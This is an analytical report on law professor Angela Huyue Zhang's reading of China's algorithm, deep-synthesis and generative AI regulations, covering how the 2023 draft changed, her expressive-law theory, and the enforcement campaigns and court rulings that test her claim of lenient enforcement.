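# Angela Huyue Zhang on China's Regulation of Algorithms and Generative AI

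## Angela Huyue Zhang and the three regulations she interprets

Angela Huyue Zhang is a professor of law at the University of Southern California who studies how the Chinese state regulates technology companies. She came to the subject through competition law. Her curriculum vitae (Zhang, 2024) lists a University of Chicago doctorate on the economics of China's Anti-Monopoly Law, antitrust practice in Brussels and London, and posts at King's College London and, from 2017 to 2024, the University of Hong Kong. Her second book, *High Wire* (2024), examines how Chinese regulators left the country's large internet companies mostly alone for years, then cracked down on them between 2020 and 2022. She explains such swings with a "dynamic pyramid model", which describes Chinese regulation as hierarchical, volatile and fragile. Hendrix (2024) notes in *How China Regulates Tech* that the model centers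 on the main players and their incentives. Her main work on AI is an article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, which circulated as a working paper from early 2024 and was published in the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law* in 2025. This report cites the working paper. She has also made her case in newspaper commentaries, and the title of one from May 2023 comes close to summarizing her argument: "China Has Too Much Invested in AI to Smother Its Development".

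Zhang interprets three national regulations that Chinese authorities issued between December 2021 and July 2023. The first covers the algorithms that choose what people see online, the second covers AI-generated or altered media, and the third covers generative AI services such as chatbots. Her argument depends on both what the regulations require and what they leave open.

### The internet regulator and the Toutiao case

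The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of all three regulations. It is both a Communist Party organ and a state agency. Zhang describes it as drawing its authority from a Party commission on cybersecurity that Xi Jinping chairs, and its predecessor was part of the Party's propaganda department. The CAC first handled cybersecurity and information control, then became a powerful data regulator, and has more recently moved into areas far from propaganda, such as securities offerings and price discrimination.

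Recommendation algorithms caught the attention of such an agency early because they took over a decision that editors used to make. The Party can instruct an editor, but no editor chooses the stories in a feed that ranks them by what each user is likely to open. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" in Chinese state media back to a 2017 backlash against ByteDance, which also owns TikTok. ByteDance's news apps used algorithms to fill their feeds, and the Party saw this as a threat to its power to set the agenda of public discussion.

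The backlash peaked in April 2018, when Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, was temporarily removed from Chinese app stores for circulating content that the authorities considered inappropriate. ByteDance blamed its algorithms, explaining that they recommended videos based on users' preferences and general popularity, without assessing whether the videos were good or true. This was an odd defence, because it described exactly what the Party feared. The authorities ordered corrections, including a combination of automated and human review to bring the content into line with socialist values. Later that year, the CAC called on the big social media platforms to remove accounts that spread misinformation, pornography or illegal advertising.

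Zhang treats the Toutiao case as an early sign of the main motive behind all the later rules, the fear that AI will weaken the state's control over public discourse. That fear seems to explain the origins of the rules, but it does not account for everything that ended up in them.

### Three sets of rules, each built on the last

The first regulation, on algorithmic recommendation, dates from 31 December 2021 and took effect on 1 March 2022. It covers companies whose online services use recommendation algorithms, including news feeds, online shops and food delivery platforms. Its content rules stem from the Toutiao affair. Companies must "uphold mainstream value orientations", and their staff must manually adjust lists of trending topics to reflect government priorities. Beyond propaganda, the regulation also protects users and workers. Users may turn off recommendations, delete the tags a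 platform uses to profile them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. Platforms may not use algorithms for excessive price discrimination, and they must protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Sheehan attributes these protections to public anger over delivery riders' working conditions and to the campaign then under way against large platforms.

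The CAC began requiring security assessments in 2017, at first for new technologies in online news. In 2018 it extended the requirement to any internet service with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", meaning any service that can shape opinion or bring people together to act. The 2021 regulation kept the assessment and the same test for which services need it. It also added the algorithm filing, an entry in a new government registry in which companies disclose how their algorithms work.

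The second regulation covers "deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent popularised because "deepfakes" had become politically awkward. The CAC and two ministries adopted it on 25 November 2022, and it came into force on 10 January 2023. It applies to providers of services that generate or alter voice, text, images or video. They must keep the output within the state's content controls, which include a ban on fake news, and conspicuously label synthetic material that might mislead the public. They must also register users under their real names and prompt anyone who edits another person's face or voice to obtain that person's consent. The regulation took its filing requirement from the recommendation rules, and the CAC published a first list of filed deep synthesis algorithms in June 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations*. By then the regulation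 already looked dated, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT five days after its adoption.

The CAC therefore wrote a third regulation, publishing a draft in April 2023. On 10 July, it and six other central bodies issued a noticeably softer final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They do not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

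For providers covered by the regulation, the heaviest duty concerns content. A provider is responsible as the producer of what its model generates, much as if it had published the text itself. It must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and exclude forbidden content such as incitement to subversion, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". When it finds illegal output, it must stop and remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Providers must also obtain training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using any personal information in the data.

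Much of the rest comes from other rules. The Interim Measures refer providers to the deep synthesis rules for labels, the recommendation rules for the filing, and "relevant state provisions" for the security assessment. Regulators are to punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws have no relevant provision, regulators can warn providers, criticise them publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Sheehan sees this reuse as a method in which each narrow regulation gives officials tools and experience for the next one.

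All three regulations remain part of Chinese law, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) records, and China has added newer rules, such as those of April 2026 on human-like AI companions.

### A chatbot on its way to the public

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu has built a general-purpose chatbot and wants to offer it to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures apply because the chatbot is for the public. If it were only for the company's own staff, the Measures would not apply and the start-up could launch it immediately.

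Next the company has to work out whether Article 17 covers its service. Only services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) illustrates the first term with forums and blogs, which can influence public opinion, and the second with services that could encourage or organise collective action. A cautious lawyer would assume that a chatbot is covered, because it answers questions about history and politics for a mass audience and will draft a petition on request, even though it is not a forum or blog and its users do not see one another's conversations. A tool that only removes noise from recordings probably is not covered, but the boundary is vague enough that many companies would prefer to ask.

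For the assessment, the start-up examines its training data and the chatbot's answers for prohibited and harmful content. Chinese standards set out what to look for. The appendix to one of them, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists 31 categories of risk, including the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. *AIR 2024* (2024), a comparison of government rules with company policies, interprets the appendix as requiring companies to mitigate each one. Another safety standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is meant to support the filing, testing and evaluation of services of this kind. Zhang cites lawyers who found the assessment notably stricter than those for ordinary online services, since it demands more detail and takes longer.

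The start-up then files its algorithm in the CAC's registry. It describes how it trained the model, which datasets it used, and how it will deploy the model, and adds a self-assessment report on the algorithm's security. The public can see a shortened version. If the company later changes the algorithm, it has to amend the filing. Inspectors can also ask it at any time to explain where its training data came from and how its staff labelled the data.

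Article 17 does not require anyone's permission for the launch. The Interim Measures mention permits only in Article 23, which concerns permits that other laws may require. On a literal reading, our start-up can launch once it has completed its assessment and filing.

Zhang nevertheless calls the result a licensing requirement, the first of its kind in any country. Her reasons are that the assessment and the filing come before the launch, that the CAC decides whether they are in order, and that the first large companies opened their chatbots to the general public at the end of August 2023, once the CAC had approved them. Practising lawyers McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) describe something similar in *Regulating AI in China*. They list a filing specifically for generative AI services, which lets regulators see what is coming onto the market and step in where necessary. The filing works as a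 licence in practice, because the authority can hold it up and companies do not dare to launch without it.

The word "licensing" can mislead, however. The requirement covers only services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, so the statement in *AIR 2024* that China requires generative AI services to "be licensed by the government" is broader than the law. The word also describes the first months of the Interim Measures better than later practice. Lawyers told Zhang in December 2023 that many companies by then merely had to register their assessment with a local office of the CAC.

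### The reading Zhang opposes

A country in which a chatbot needs official clearance before the public may use it looks like a country that is holding its AI industry back, and many observers have drawn that conclusion. *AIR 2024* calls the Chinese approach "relatively restrictive" next to those of the European Union and the United States. In the April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules, Sheehan found a demand that training data and output be "true and accurate", which he thought a chatbot might never be able to meet. (He did not write off the rules as a whole, and urged other governments to learn from them.)

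Worries about over-regulation were based on events as well as the texts of the regulations. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. Shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Investors also remembered the 2020 to 2022 campaign against the internet companies, which had started with very little warning. Zhang concedes that the worries are "not unwarranted".

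She still thinks they mistake the direction of policy. She argues that, except when controlling content, the state uses its AI rules mainly to tell companies, regulators and courts that it wants the industry to grow, and it enforces them leniently. This gives Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, but it also lets dangers build up until the government reacts late and perhaps abruptly.

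In an October 2023 commentary, Zhang (2023) wrote that regulation would for now be "an enabler, rather than an impediment" for Chinese AI firms. She did not mean this as praise, and warned in the same piece that a state that fails to protect its citizens' legitimate interests and shields large technology firms from accountability may later lose productivity and stifle innovation.

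## Why she reads the generative AI rules as support for industry

Zhang's argument that China uses its AI rules to encourage the industry starts from a theory of why people obey the law. Legal scholars have mostly said that people obey either because they fear sanctions (deterrence) or because they regard the authority as legitimate and feel bound to comply. Richard McAdams, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposed a third mechanism, the expressive power of law, in which a law changes behaviour by informing people and helping them coordinate, apart from any threat or sense of duty.

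McAdams illustrates coordination with a one-way traffic sign, an example retold in the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*. A driver who sees the sign expects other drivers to follow it, and nobody wants a head-on collision, so the sign could work without police or respect for the government. Game theorists call such a shared expectation a focal point. In *The Expressive Powers of Law*, McAdams illustrates the information function with anti-smoking laws. Smokers learn from these laws that lawmakers take the health risks seriously and that the public disapproves of smoking, and some change their habits.

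### Why the theory might fit China

Zhang thinks this power is especially strong in China, partly because policy there often overrides law when the law is unclear. Chinese lawyers have a saying that law decides small cases and politics decides major ones. Officials' careers depend on their superiors, and the Party oversees the courts, so agencies and judges use the discretion a vague statute leaves them to follow the leadership's current priorities. People can therefore learn something even from a gap in a statute.

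Her best illustration is the variable interest entity, or VIE, the structure through which almost all Chinese internet companies have raised money abroad. Chinese law forbids foreign investment in the internet sector. To get around this, foreign investors buy shares in an offshore holding company, often in the Cayman Islands. The holding company sets up a Chinese subsidiary, and the company that runs the business agrees by contract to pass its profits to that subsidiary. For two decades the government neither permitted nor prohibited the arrangement. In 2015 the Ministry of Commerce proposed a Foreign Investment Law with stricter controls on VIEs, but the law that passed in 2019 left those provisions out. The legal position had not changed, but many investors and lawyers took the omission as a sign that the government would tolerate VIEs.

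Zhang also argues that passing a law is a more credible signal than announcing a policy because it is harder to do. Chinese ministries have conflicting missions and often send conflicting messages. They have to bargain over a law before it passes, so observers can infer from its passage that its backers had real political support. The higher a law ranks, the more powerful the people who had to agree to it. This argument fits her main example a little awkwardly, since the Interim Measures are departmental rules, which rank well below a national law.

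Her remaining reason is that Chinese leaders use law to mobilise officials in campaigns. In November 2020, regulators published draft rules on online lending and draft antitrust guidelines for platforms within about ten days of each other. Agencies in fields as different as data security and education took these drafts as a signal to act against large technology companies, so a text can evidently have this effect before it is adopted.

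The expressive theory of law can explain why officials follow policy signals in the AI rules, even if they do so to protect their careers. That motive may look like a response to deterrence, but the threat comes from the personnel system, while the rules show officials what their superiors want. Nadler (2017), discussing McAdams's book, argued that law works expressively more by shaping group norms than by changing individual attitudes, which could plausibly happen in a bureaucracy where everyone watches the same superiors. But the signal influences officials only to the extent that they believe it reflects the leadership's wishes.

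### What changed between April and July 2023

Zhang's main evidence is the difference between the CAC's April 2023 draft and the final Interim Measures of July. Readers can compare the two article by article using the translations in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
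|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All generative AI services offered to the public (Art. 6) | Only services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure accuracy and objectivity (Art. 7) | "Effective measures" to increase them (Art. 7) |
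| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain or otherwise adjust the model within three months (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model with no fixed deadline, report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end service, even for breaches of business ethics or "social virtue" (Art. 19) | Illegal activity only; warnings and limits are also possible; keep records and report (Art. 14) |
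| Profiling users from their inputs | Forbidden unless other laws provide otherwise (Art. 11) | No such ban (Art. 11) |
| Fines where other laws are silent | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |

Zhang is right about the general direction, but some of the changes are smaller than she suggests. She relies heavily on the limit to public-facing services. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* likewise treats the words "to the public" as an addition. The English translation of the draft's Article 2 supports this reading, since it appears to cover all research, development and use. The Chinese sentence, however, reads more naturally as covering people who develop or use generative AI to serve the public, so the April draft probably already contained the limit.

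According to Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the draft left it unclear whether the rules applied to a service licensed to one private company for internal use. The final text settled this by adding an express exemption for organisations that do not offer the technology to the public. But Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, point out that "the public" in Chinese law can include companies, provided that the users are not fixed in advance. A model sold to any firm that signs up could therefore still fall under the Measures.

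The narrower assessment requirement looks like the more important cut. (Even here a good lawyer might have argued for the narrow reading in April, because the draft referred to the 2018 assessment rules, which already had this limit.)

Zhang describes the new duty on accuracy as taking "appropriate measures" and exercising due diligence. She concludes that liability moved towards a negligence standard, under which a careful provider is not at fault for an error. The articles she cites require "effective" measures and do not mention due diligence. This difference could matter in court, because Abiri and Huang argue that Chinese law usually judges whether measures are "effective" by their results, citing the law on noise pollution as an example. Sun and Zeng, like Zhang, see a shift from guaranteeing an outcome to behaving properly.

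The wording alone cannot settle this, but the duty became lighter on either view. Under the April draft, a provider broke the rule if its chatbot invented a date. Under the final text, the provider has to make the chatbot more accurate, and Abiri and Huang themselves acknowledge that the benchmark changed from absolute to relative. The list of forbidden content also narrowed, from "false information" to information that is both fake and harmful.

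Removing the deadline for retraining was also a real concession, because retraining a large model is expensive. The China Project noted that the cost would have been especially hard on open-source developers and anyone supporting older models. The final text still lists retraining as one way to correct a model.

Some other deletions changed less. The draft's fine would have applied only where no other law covered the violation, and the personal information law already allows fines of up to one million yuan on a company that refuses to correct a violation. The draft's real-name registration requirement only repeated a duty from the Cybersecurity Law, and the deep synthesis rules still impose that duty. Abiri and Huang nevertheless call the requirement's removal a clear win for companies and privacy advocates.

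The final text is also stricter in places. It adds national security as a purpose, requires providers to report illegal content and illegal use, and allows the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. These additions mostly serve the state's control of information, while most of the deletions help companies, which is roughly the pattern Zhang's theory predicts.

### Whether the growth ministries defeated the CAC

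Zhang attributes the softening to a contest within the government. In an interview with The Wire China, she described a pro-regulation faction around the CAC and a pro-growth faction made up of the science ministry, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. She concluded that the pro-growth faction had won. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final text, including all three in the pro-growth faction. The final text also added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to its legal bases. The science ministry oversees that law, which is intended to support innovation.

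The number of agencies that signed the 2023 rules is weak evidence that the rules support industry. According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, the CAC also drafted the recommendation and deep synthesis rules alone, and other ministries signed the final versions. Several agencies may sign restrictive rules too. According to a University of Cologne blog post, the CAC and four other agencies issued the April 2026 rules on human-like AI, which treat emotional dependence as a distinct risk. The identity of the 2023 signatories matters more. The planning agency and the science ministry had signed neither of the two earlier regulations, and The China Project noted that both were listed above the industry and police ministries.

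The timing is harder to reconcile with the view that the CAC was defeated. The public consultation closed on 10 May 2023, and Sun and Zeng report that the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, so it had accepted the softer text within thirteen days. Air University, a US Air Force institution, also records that the CAC approved the Measures at one of its own office meetings. Rival ministries may have forced it to accept the changes, but nobody has published an account of the negotiations, and Zhang writes only that the text "appears to be" a compromise.

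Companies and legal scholars could have persuaded the CAC instead. Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, from legal experts, and from research institutes attached to the industry ministry. (They agree with Zhang that the CAC lost ground, but Zeng was her research assistant on the article, so this is not independent support.) Abiri and Huang describe a seminar on the draft where scholars, many of them linked to the industry, asked for simpler identity requirements, a focus on illegal uses, and less specific rules on training data. Wang Liming, one of the drafters of China's civil code, argued that strict liability would hold back the technology. These critics got much of what they wanted in the final text.

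### A signal or an ordinary consultation

Regulators may have softened the draft simply because it was flawed, in which case the changes may be weak evidence of the state's intentions. No chatbot developer could have guaranteed that its output was true, and the three-month deadline was almost unworkable. A competent agency would have changed both requirements after reading the comments, whatever its view of growth.

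Zhang's theory allows for lobbying, though. She describes a similar process with China's E-Commerce Law, whose first draft contained eight detailed provisions on data protection. Most of them disappeared after technology companies lobbied hard, but she still treats the lenient result as a strong signal to investors. Officials learn something about the political climate when they see companies win such concessions, whatever the motives for granting them.

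The changes that feasibility does not explain are more useful evidence, and they favour Zhang's reading. Providers could have obeyed a ban on profiling users and suspended customers who produced spam, but the drafters removed the ban and narrowed the grounds for suspension. They also added a promise of "tolerant and cautious" management in Article 3, which no technical objection required. But Zhang's own examples suggest that Chinese drafts often become milder before adoption, and the more often that happens, the less an observer can learn from any one case.

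Sheehan raises a different difficulty. He argues that Xi and other top leaders sometimes give general guidance but were not the key players in shaping the AI rules, and that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies did most of that work. For example, the anger over delivery riders that shaped the recommendation rules began with a magazine article. If the generative AI rules developed the same way, a softer clause may reflect a professor's persuasive memo more than a decision by the leadership.

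His paper covers only the first two regulations. He also says that Xi sets the direction of policy and provides the "ultimate backstop", and he describes a mechanism much like Zhang's, in which lower-level regulators and businesses take prominent articles in state media as signals. It seems safest to say that officials learned from the Measures what the leadership would tolerate. Zhang's stronger claim, that the Measures conveyed the leadership's own preference, needs evidence from outside the text.

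### The rules as a plan for coordination

Zhang finds a second expressive function in the articles that impose no duties on companies. Articles 5, 6 and 16 encourage cooperation and divide up work, and she reads them as industrial policy in legal form. She connects them to China's "whole of society" approach, which has roots in the planned economy and which the government revived around 2019 to achieve breakthroughs in critical technologies.

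Under Article 16, each agency is to manage generative AI within its own field, which matters because the technology falls under so many agencies. Article 5 encourages companies, universities and industry associations to work together. Such collaboration was already common in Chinese AI. Zhang cites research on 26 large models released between 2020 and 2022, more than half of which involved partnerships with leading universities or research institutes. The CAC and the three growth ministries lead the main industry association, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has over 500 members.

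Article 6 promotes public training data and more efficient use of computing power, because Chinese developers are short of both data and computing power. Only about 1.5 percent of websites are in Chinese, compared with 56 percent in English, and companies such as Tencent restrict outside access to their social media content. Censorship makes the shortage worse, since a model trained on uncensored text is harder to keep off forbidden subjects. China depended heavily on the American company Nvidia for chips, and US export restrictions had cut off the most advanced ones. By late August 2023 Beijing had released 59 training datasets from 26 organisations, and by early 2024 at least 17 city governments had reportedly promised vouchers to help start-ups pay for computing.

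The same article calls for China to take part in writing international AI rules. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip restrictions. Zhang expects limited results, because much of the rule-making happens in bodies China does not belong to, such as the G7 and the OECD.

She also argues that the Measures align local governments with Beijing. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, likewise found that local AI regulation supports industry, while central regulation both restricts and supports it. But Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted their AI laws in 2022, a year before the Measures. The China Project traces the idea of grading AI systems by risk, which Article 3 of the Measures endorses, to Shenzhen's rules, so in this case the central government seems to have followed Shenzhen.

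Much of the coordination that Zhang describes also predates the Measures. The industry alliance goes back to 2017, the national programme to build data centres in western China began in 2022, and Beijing announced its plan for shared training data in May 2023. The CAC's April draft already promised state support for innovation and international cooperation in basic AI technologies. Many of the participants were therefore working together before the Measures could serve as a focal point. The Measures may have reassured them and given later projects some legal backing, but Zhang does not show that the Measures led to any particular dataset or computing centre.

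### The opposite reading

Abiri and Huang, who teach law at two Chinese universities, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same regulation. They argue that the Measures will slow generative AI in China and that regulators may well intend this, mainly for domestic political reasons. They base this on the extent of providers' liability for their models' output and for the personal data they handle. Since the Measures do not specify which technical precautions are enough to avoid liability, a sensible company will take every precaution it can. Abiri and Huang see this as part of a longer pattern in which the government tolerates a new internet business while it tests the limits of the law, then turns to prevention and control. They also cite a meeting where the Politburo stressed the need to avoid generative AI's risks while continuing to use it for growth.

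This account describes the burden on a public chatbot fairly, and Zhang would not dispute that the state controls content strictly, but it is less convincing about the government's intent. A government that wanted to slow the development of generative AI would be unlikely to exempt laboratories and companies that develop it without offering it to the public. Abiri and Huang acknowledge that the exemption eases the pressure on many of them. Zhang's reading also fits better with a Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper, which describes 2022 to early 2025 as China's "Catch-Up Era", when the government loosened restrictions to boost growth.

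The work of the legal scholar Zhang Linghan suggests that the two readings are less opposed than they seem. Angela Zhang quotes, as evidence of the pro-growth mood, Zhang Linghan's remark in July 2023 that failing to develop AI is the biggest threat to China's security. But *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang Linghan 2026) describes China's AI rules as rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems. That description fits neither a brake on the industry nor a message to investors. Regulators can write a rule because a problem worries them and still take care that it does not hurt companies much.

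Angela Zhang does not argue that coordination from above will produce innovation, or that it gives China an advantage over the more market-driven United States. She cites research which found that competition among local governments and businesses drove much of China's progress in AI, and that there was too much rivalry between regions and too little national coordination. She also thinks the Measures commit the state only weakly because they are interim, so investors should discount them as a signal, particularly over the long term.

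## Her claim that enforcement is lenient

Zhang makes several claims when she calls enforcement lenient. She thinks AI companies can get their services approved without much trouble, and that regulators and courts do not punish them for harms such as breaches of privacy or copyright. She also thinks the state remains strict about content. These claims need different evidence, and a reader could accept one and reject another.

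Zhang's article is not quite consistent about how strictly China controls content. Most of it describes a "bifurcated approach", strict on information and lenient on everything else. The conclusion repeats this, then adds that in practice the authorities "have prioritized development rather than strict information control". Taken literally, that contradicts the rest of the article, but she may only mean that censorship has not stopped the big companies from launching their chatbots, which her evidence supports.

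### Getting approval

Zhang's evidence on approval comes from the first five months of the Interim Measures. On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect, the CAC approved services from 11 companies, including SenseTime, Baidu and Baichuan. (She put the number at eight in her October 2023 commentary, carried by the Taipei Times.) By January 2024, the CAC had approved more than 40 models and applications. Her evidence for the later shift to local registration comes from interviews she held in Hong Kong in December 2023 with unnamed lawyers and legal scholars.

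The quick approvals are weaker evidence of leniency than they appear. The companies had known since April roughly what the CAC would ask for, so they had probably done much of the work before the Measures took effect. They were also among the best-known developers in the country, and a small start-up might have waited much longer.

Later figures are more useful. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 446 services completed the national filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the latest notice on filed services from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted almost 500 services in ten months, more than in all of 2025, so the filing requirement has not kept the market small, however burdensome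 it may be for companies.

The local registration that Zhang's interviewees described exists, but it covers less than she suggests. A company that offers its own model must still file it with the national CAC. Local offices register applications that directly use a model already filed, for example through an API, and 955 had registered by the end of October 2026.

Local governments also help applicants. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports Beijing officials' announcement that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, and that developers in the city had filed 216 large models. An office that coaches applicants presumably wants them to pass, which fits Zhang's account. But two months is a significant delay for a small company with one product. The official totals also count only services that passed, so they don't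 show how many applicants failed or gave up.

### Whom the regulators punish

Zhang wrote in early 2024 that nobody had used the AI regulations to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an infringement. In her interview with The Wire China that spring, she added that regulators had not investigated any company for data violations or for infringing intellectual property. She thought regulators were "highly unlikely to take very aggressive action against any of the large AI firms". She said individuals who made deepfakes might face prosecution, but companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and MiniMax would have protection. The Interim Measures were then about eight months old, so the absence of cases was weak evidence of leniency.

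The CAC has since become far more active. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI. According to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*, the targets included uses of AI that infringe intellectual property and privacy rights. The CAC began another campaign in April 2026. Its own figures for these campaigns, and for a drive against unlabelled AI content, appear in MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*, TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026), and two 2026 Xinhua reports, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*.

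| Action | Main targets | AI products, sites and apps | Accounts | Items of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, first phase | Illegal AI applications, missing labels | over 3,500 | nearly 3,700 | over 960,000 |
| Drive announced in February 2026 | AI content without labels | no figure | 13,421 | over 543,000 |
| 2026 campaign, first phase | Unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned data, missing labels | over 14,000 | over 26,000 | over 6 million |
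| 2026 campaign, second phase | False information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation, harm to children | over 2,400 | over 49,000 | over 5.6 million |

Most of those punished seem to have been small. The cases Xinhua listed in September 2026 were mainly user accounts, with their names partly masked. Some had used AI to turn classic novels into lurid clips, and others had faked disaster scenes or put public figures' faces into vulgar videos. The list also includes a few little-known sites and apps whose chatbots produced sexual material. Those that refused to correct the problem faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

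The same announcements also present large companies as helpers. Xinhua describes Huawei checking whether apps in its store had completed their filing, and DeepSeek screening its training data for malicious samples. In the second phase, Zhejiang's internet office gave major platforms individual advice on compliance. The market regulator has even acted to protect a large developer's brand. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, mentions a case the regulator published in 2026 against a business that had used DeepSeek's name without permission.

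Large companies have faced some enforcement. In 2025 the Shanghai internet office directed Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD, three of the country's largest platforms, to remove unauthorised AI products and content, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). In May of that year a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps that had collected personal data illegally, including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi, chatbots from leading Chinese developers. The summary in OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) mentions no fine, but Zhang's remark that nobody had looked into data violations was out of date by then.

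Her prediction about aggressive action has held up better. In these cases large companies received instructions and some bad publicity, while the accounts regulators closed and the products they pulled mostly belonged to others. Comparing China with the EU and the United States in *AI Governance in China*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly find that China "rarely punishes digital platforms" and concentrates on regulating AI operators instead of protecting users. However, some pressure on large companies may never become public. The Guangdong office reported summoning companies and inspecting them on site during the 2026 campaign but did not name them.

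The campaigns also make Zhang's distinction between content and other harms less clear. A cloned voice or an app that undresses people in photographs is forbidden content, but it also wrongs a particular person. Regulators now pursue many such wrongs, though mostly by having the material taken down, which does not compensate the victim.

### *Li v. Liu* and the rulings against AI services

Zhang's main evidence about the courts is *Li v. Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided on 27 November 2023. Li had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion and sued Liu for infringing the rights to be credited as its author and to distribute it online. The court held that copyright protected the picture because Li's choice and arrangement of prompts and settings was original enough. It treated the generator as a tool, like a camera.

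Zhang counts this as judicial support for the industry because the US Copyright Office and American courts have usually refused copyright for AI-generated images, even when people put a lot of effort into them. The presiding judge, Zhu Ge, also said in an interview that protecting such pictures would encourage people to create with AI and so help the technology develop.

Still, Zhang thinks the decision could backfire. People who make similar pictures with similar tools may sue one another in large numbers, and courts and legislators would then have to rework copyright law. A flood of AI-generated work could also discourage human artists and writers. Chinese developers, who are already short of good human-made training material, would then have even less of it.

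However, the case is weak evidence that enforcement is lenient. No AI company was a party, so the court did not excuse one from anything. Copyright in a picture also does not settle whether a developer may train on other people's pictures. Judge Zhu's remarks do show that one court took the industry's growth into account, but the Legal 500 notes that courts in Suzhou and Shanghai refused copyright for AI-generated images because they found too little human creativity. If Beijing sent judges a signal on this question, they did not all interpret it the same way.

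Lawsuits against providers of AI services are a better test. The first well-known cases concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI company liable because its service generated pictures of the character, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The court drew on the Interim Measures to decide what care the company should have taken, such as giving rights holders a way to complain and warning users not to infringe copyright. Zhang was still working on her paper after this ruling, since she cites events from March 2024, so she was wrong to write that nobody had used the AI rules to hold a company accountable.

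The defendant in Hangzhou ran a platform where users could train small add-on models to reproduce Ultraman. It lost in 2024, and at the end of that year the city's intermediate court upheld an award of 30,000 yuan. According to The Legal 500, that court reasoned that a platform can be liable for contributing to infringement if it profits from the infringement and fails to take reasonable measures to review content. A court in Changsha likewise ruled that a platform with infringing AI-generated video clips on its own servers could not avoid responsibility by calling itself a mere technical provider.

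Other rulings involve people's identities and reputations. The Beijing Internet Court found that an AI companion app had infringed a person's rights by using their name and likeness without permission. It also held that facial data in face-swapping apps is personal information. In a case about an AI search function that produced false information, the court held that a platform cannot escape liability for defamation by blaming the model's tendency to make things up.

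Courts have also ruled in companies' favour. In what the same guide calls China's first AI hallucination case, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service rather than a product, so a provider is liable only if it was at fault. This is close to the negligence standard Zhang reads into the Interim Measures. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court has held that competition law can protect a model's structure and parameters when a company has invested heavily in them.

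Chinese courts are clearly willing to rule against AI services, but the awards in the Ultraman cases were too small to make a large developer change how it trains its models. Awards of this size might matter if thousands of rights holders sued. Apart from the Guangzhou case, the courts seem to have relied mostly on ordinary copyright, personality and tort law. Zhang's point about the AI regulations themselves therefore holds up better than her broader suggestion that judges would be lenient with the industry.

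### An advantage over European and American companies

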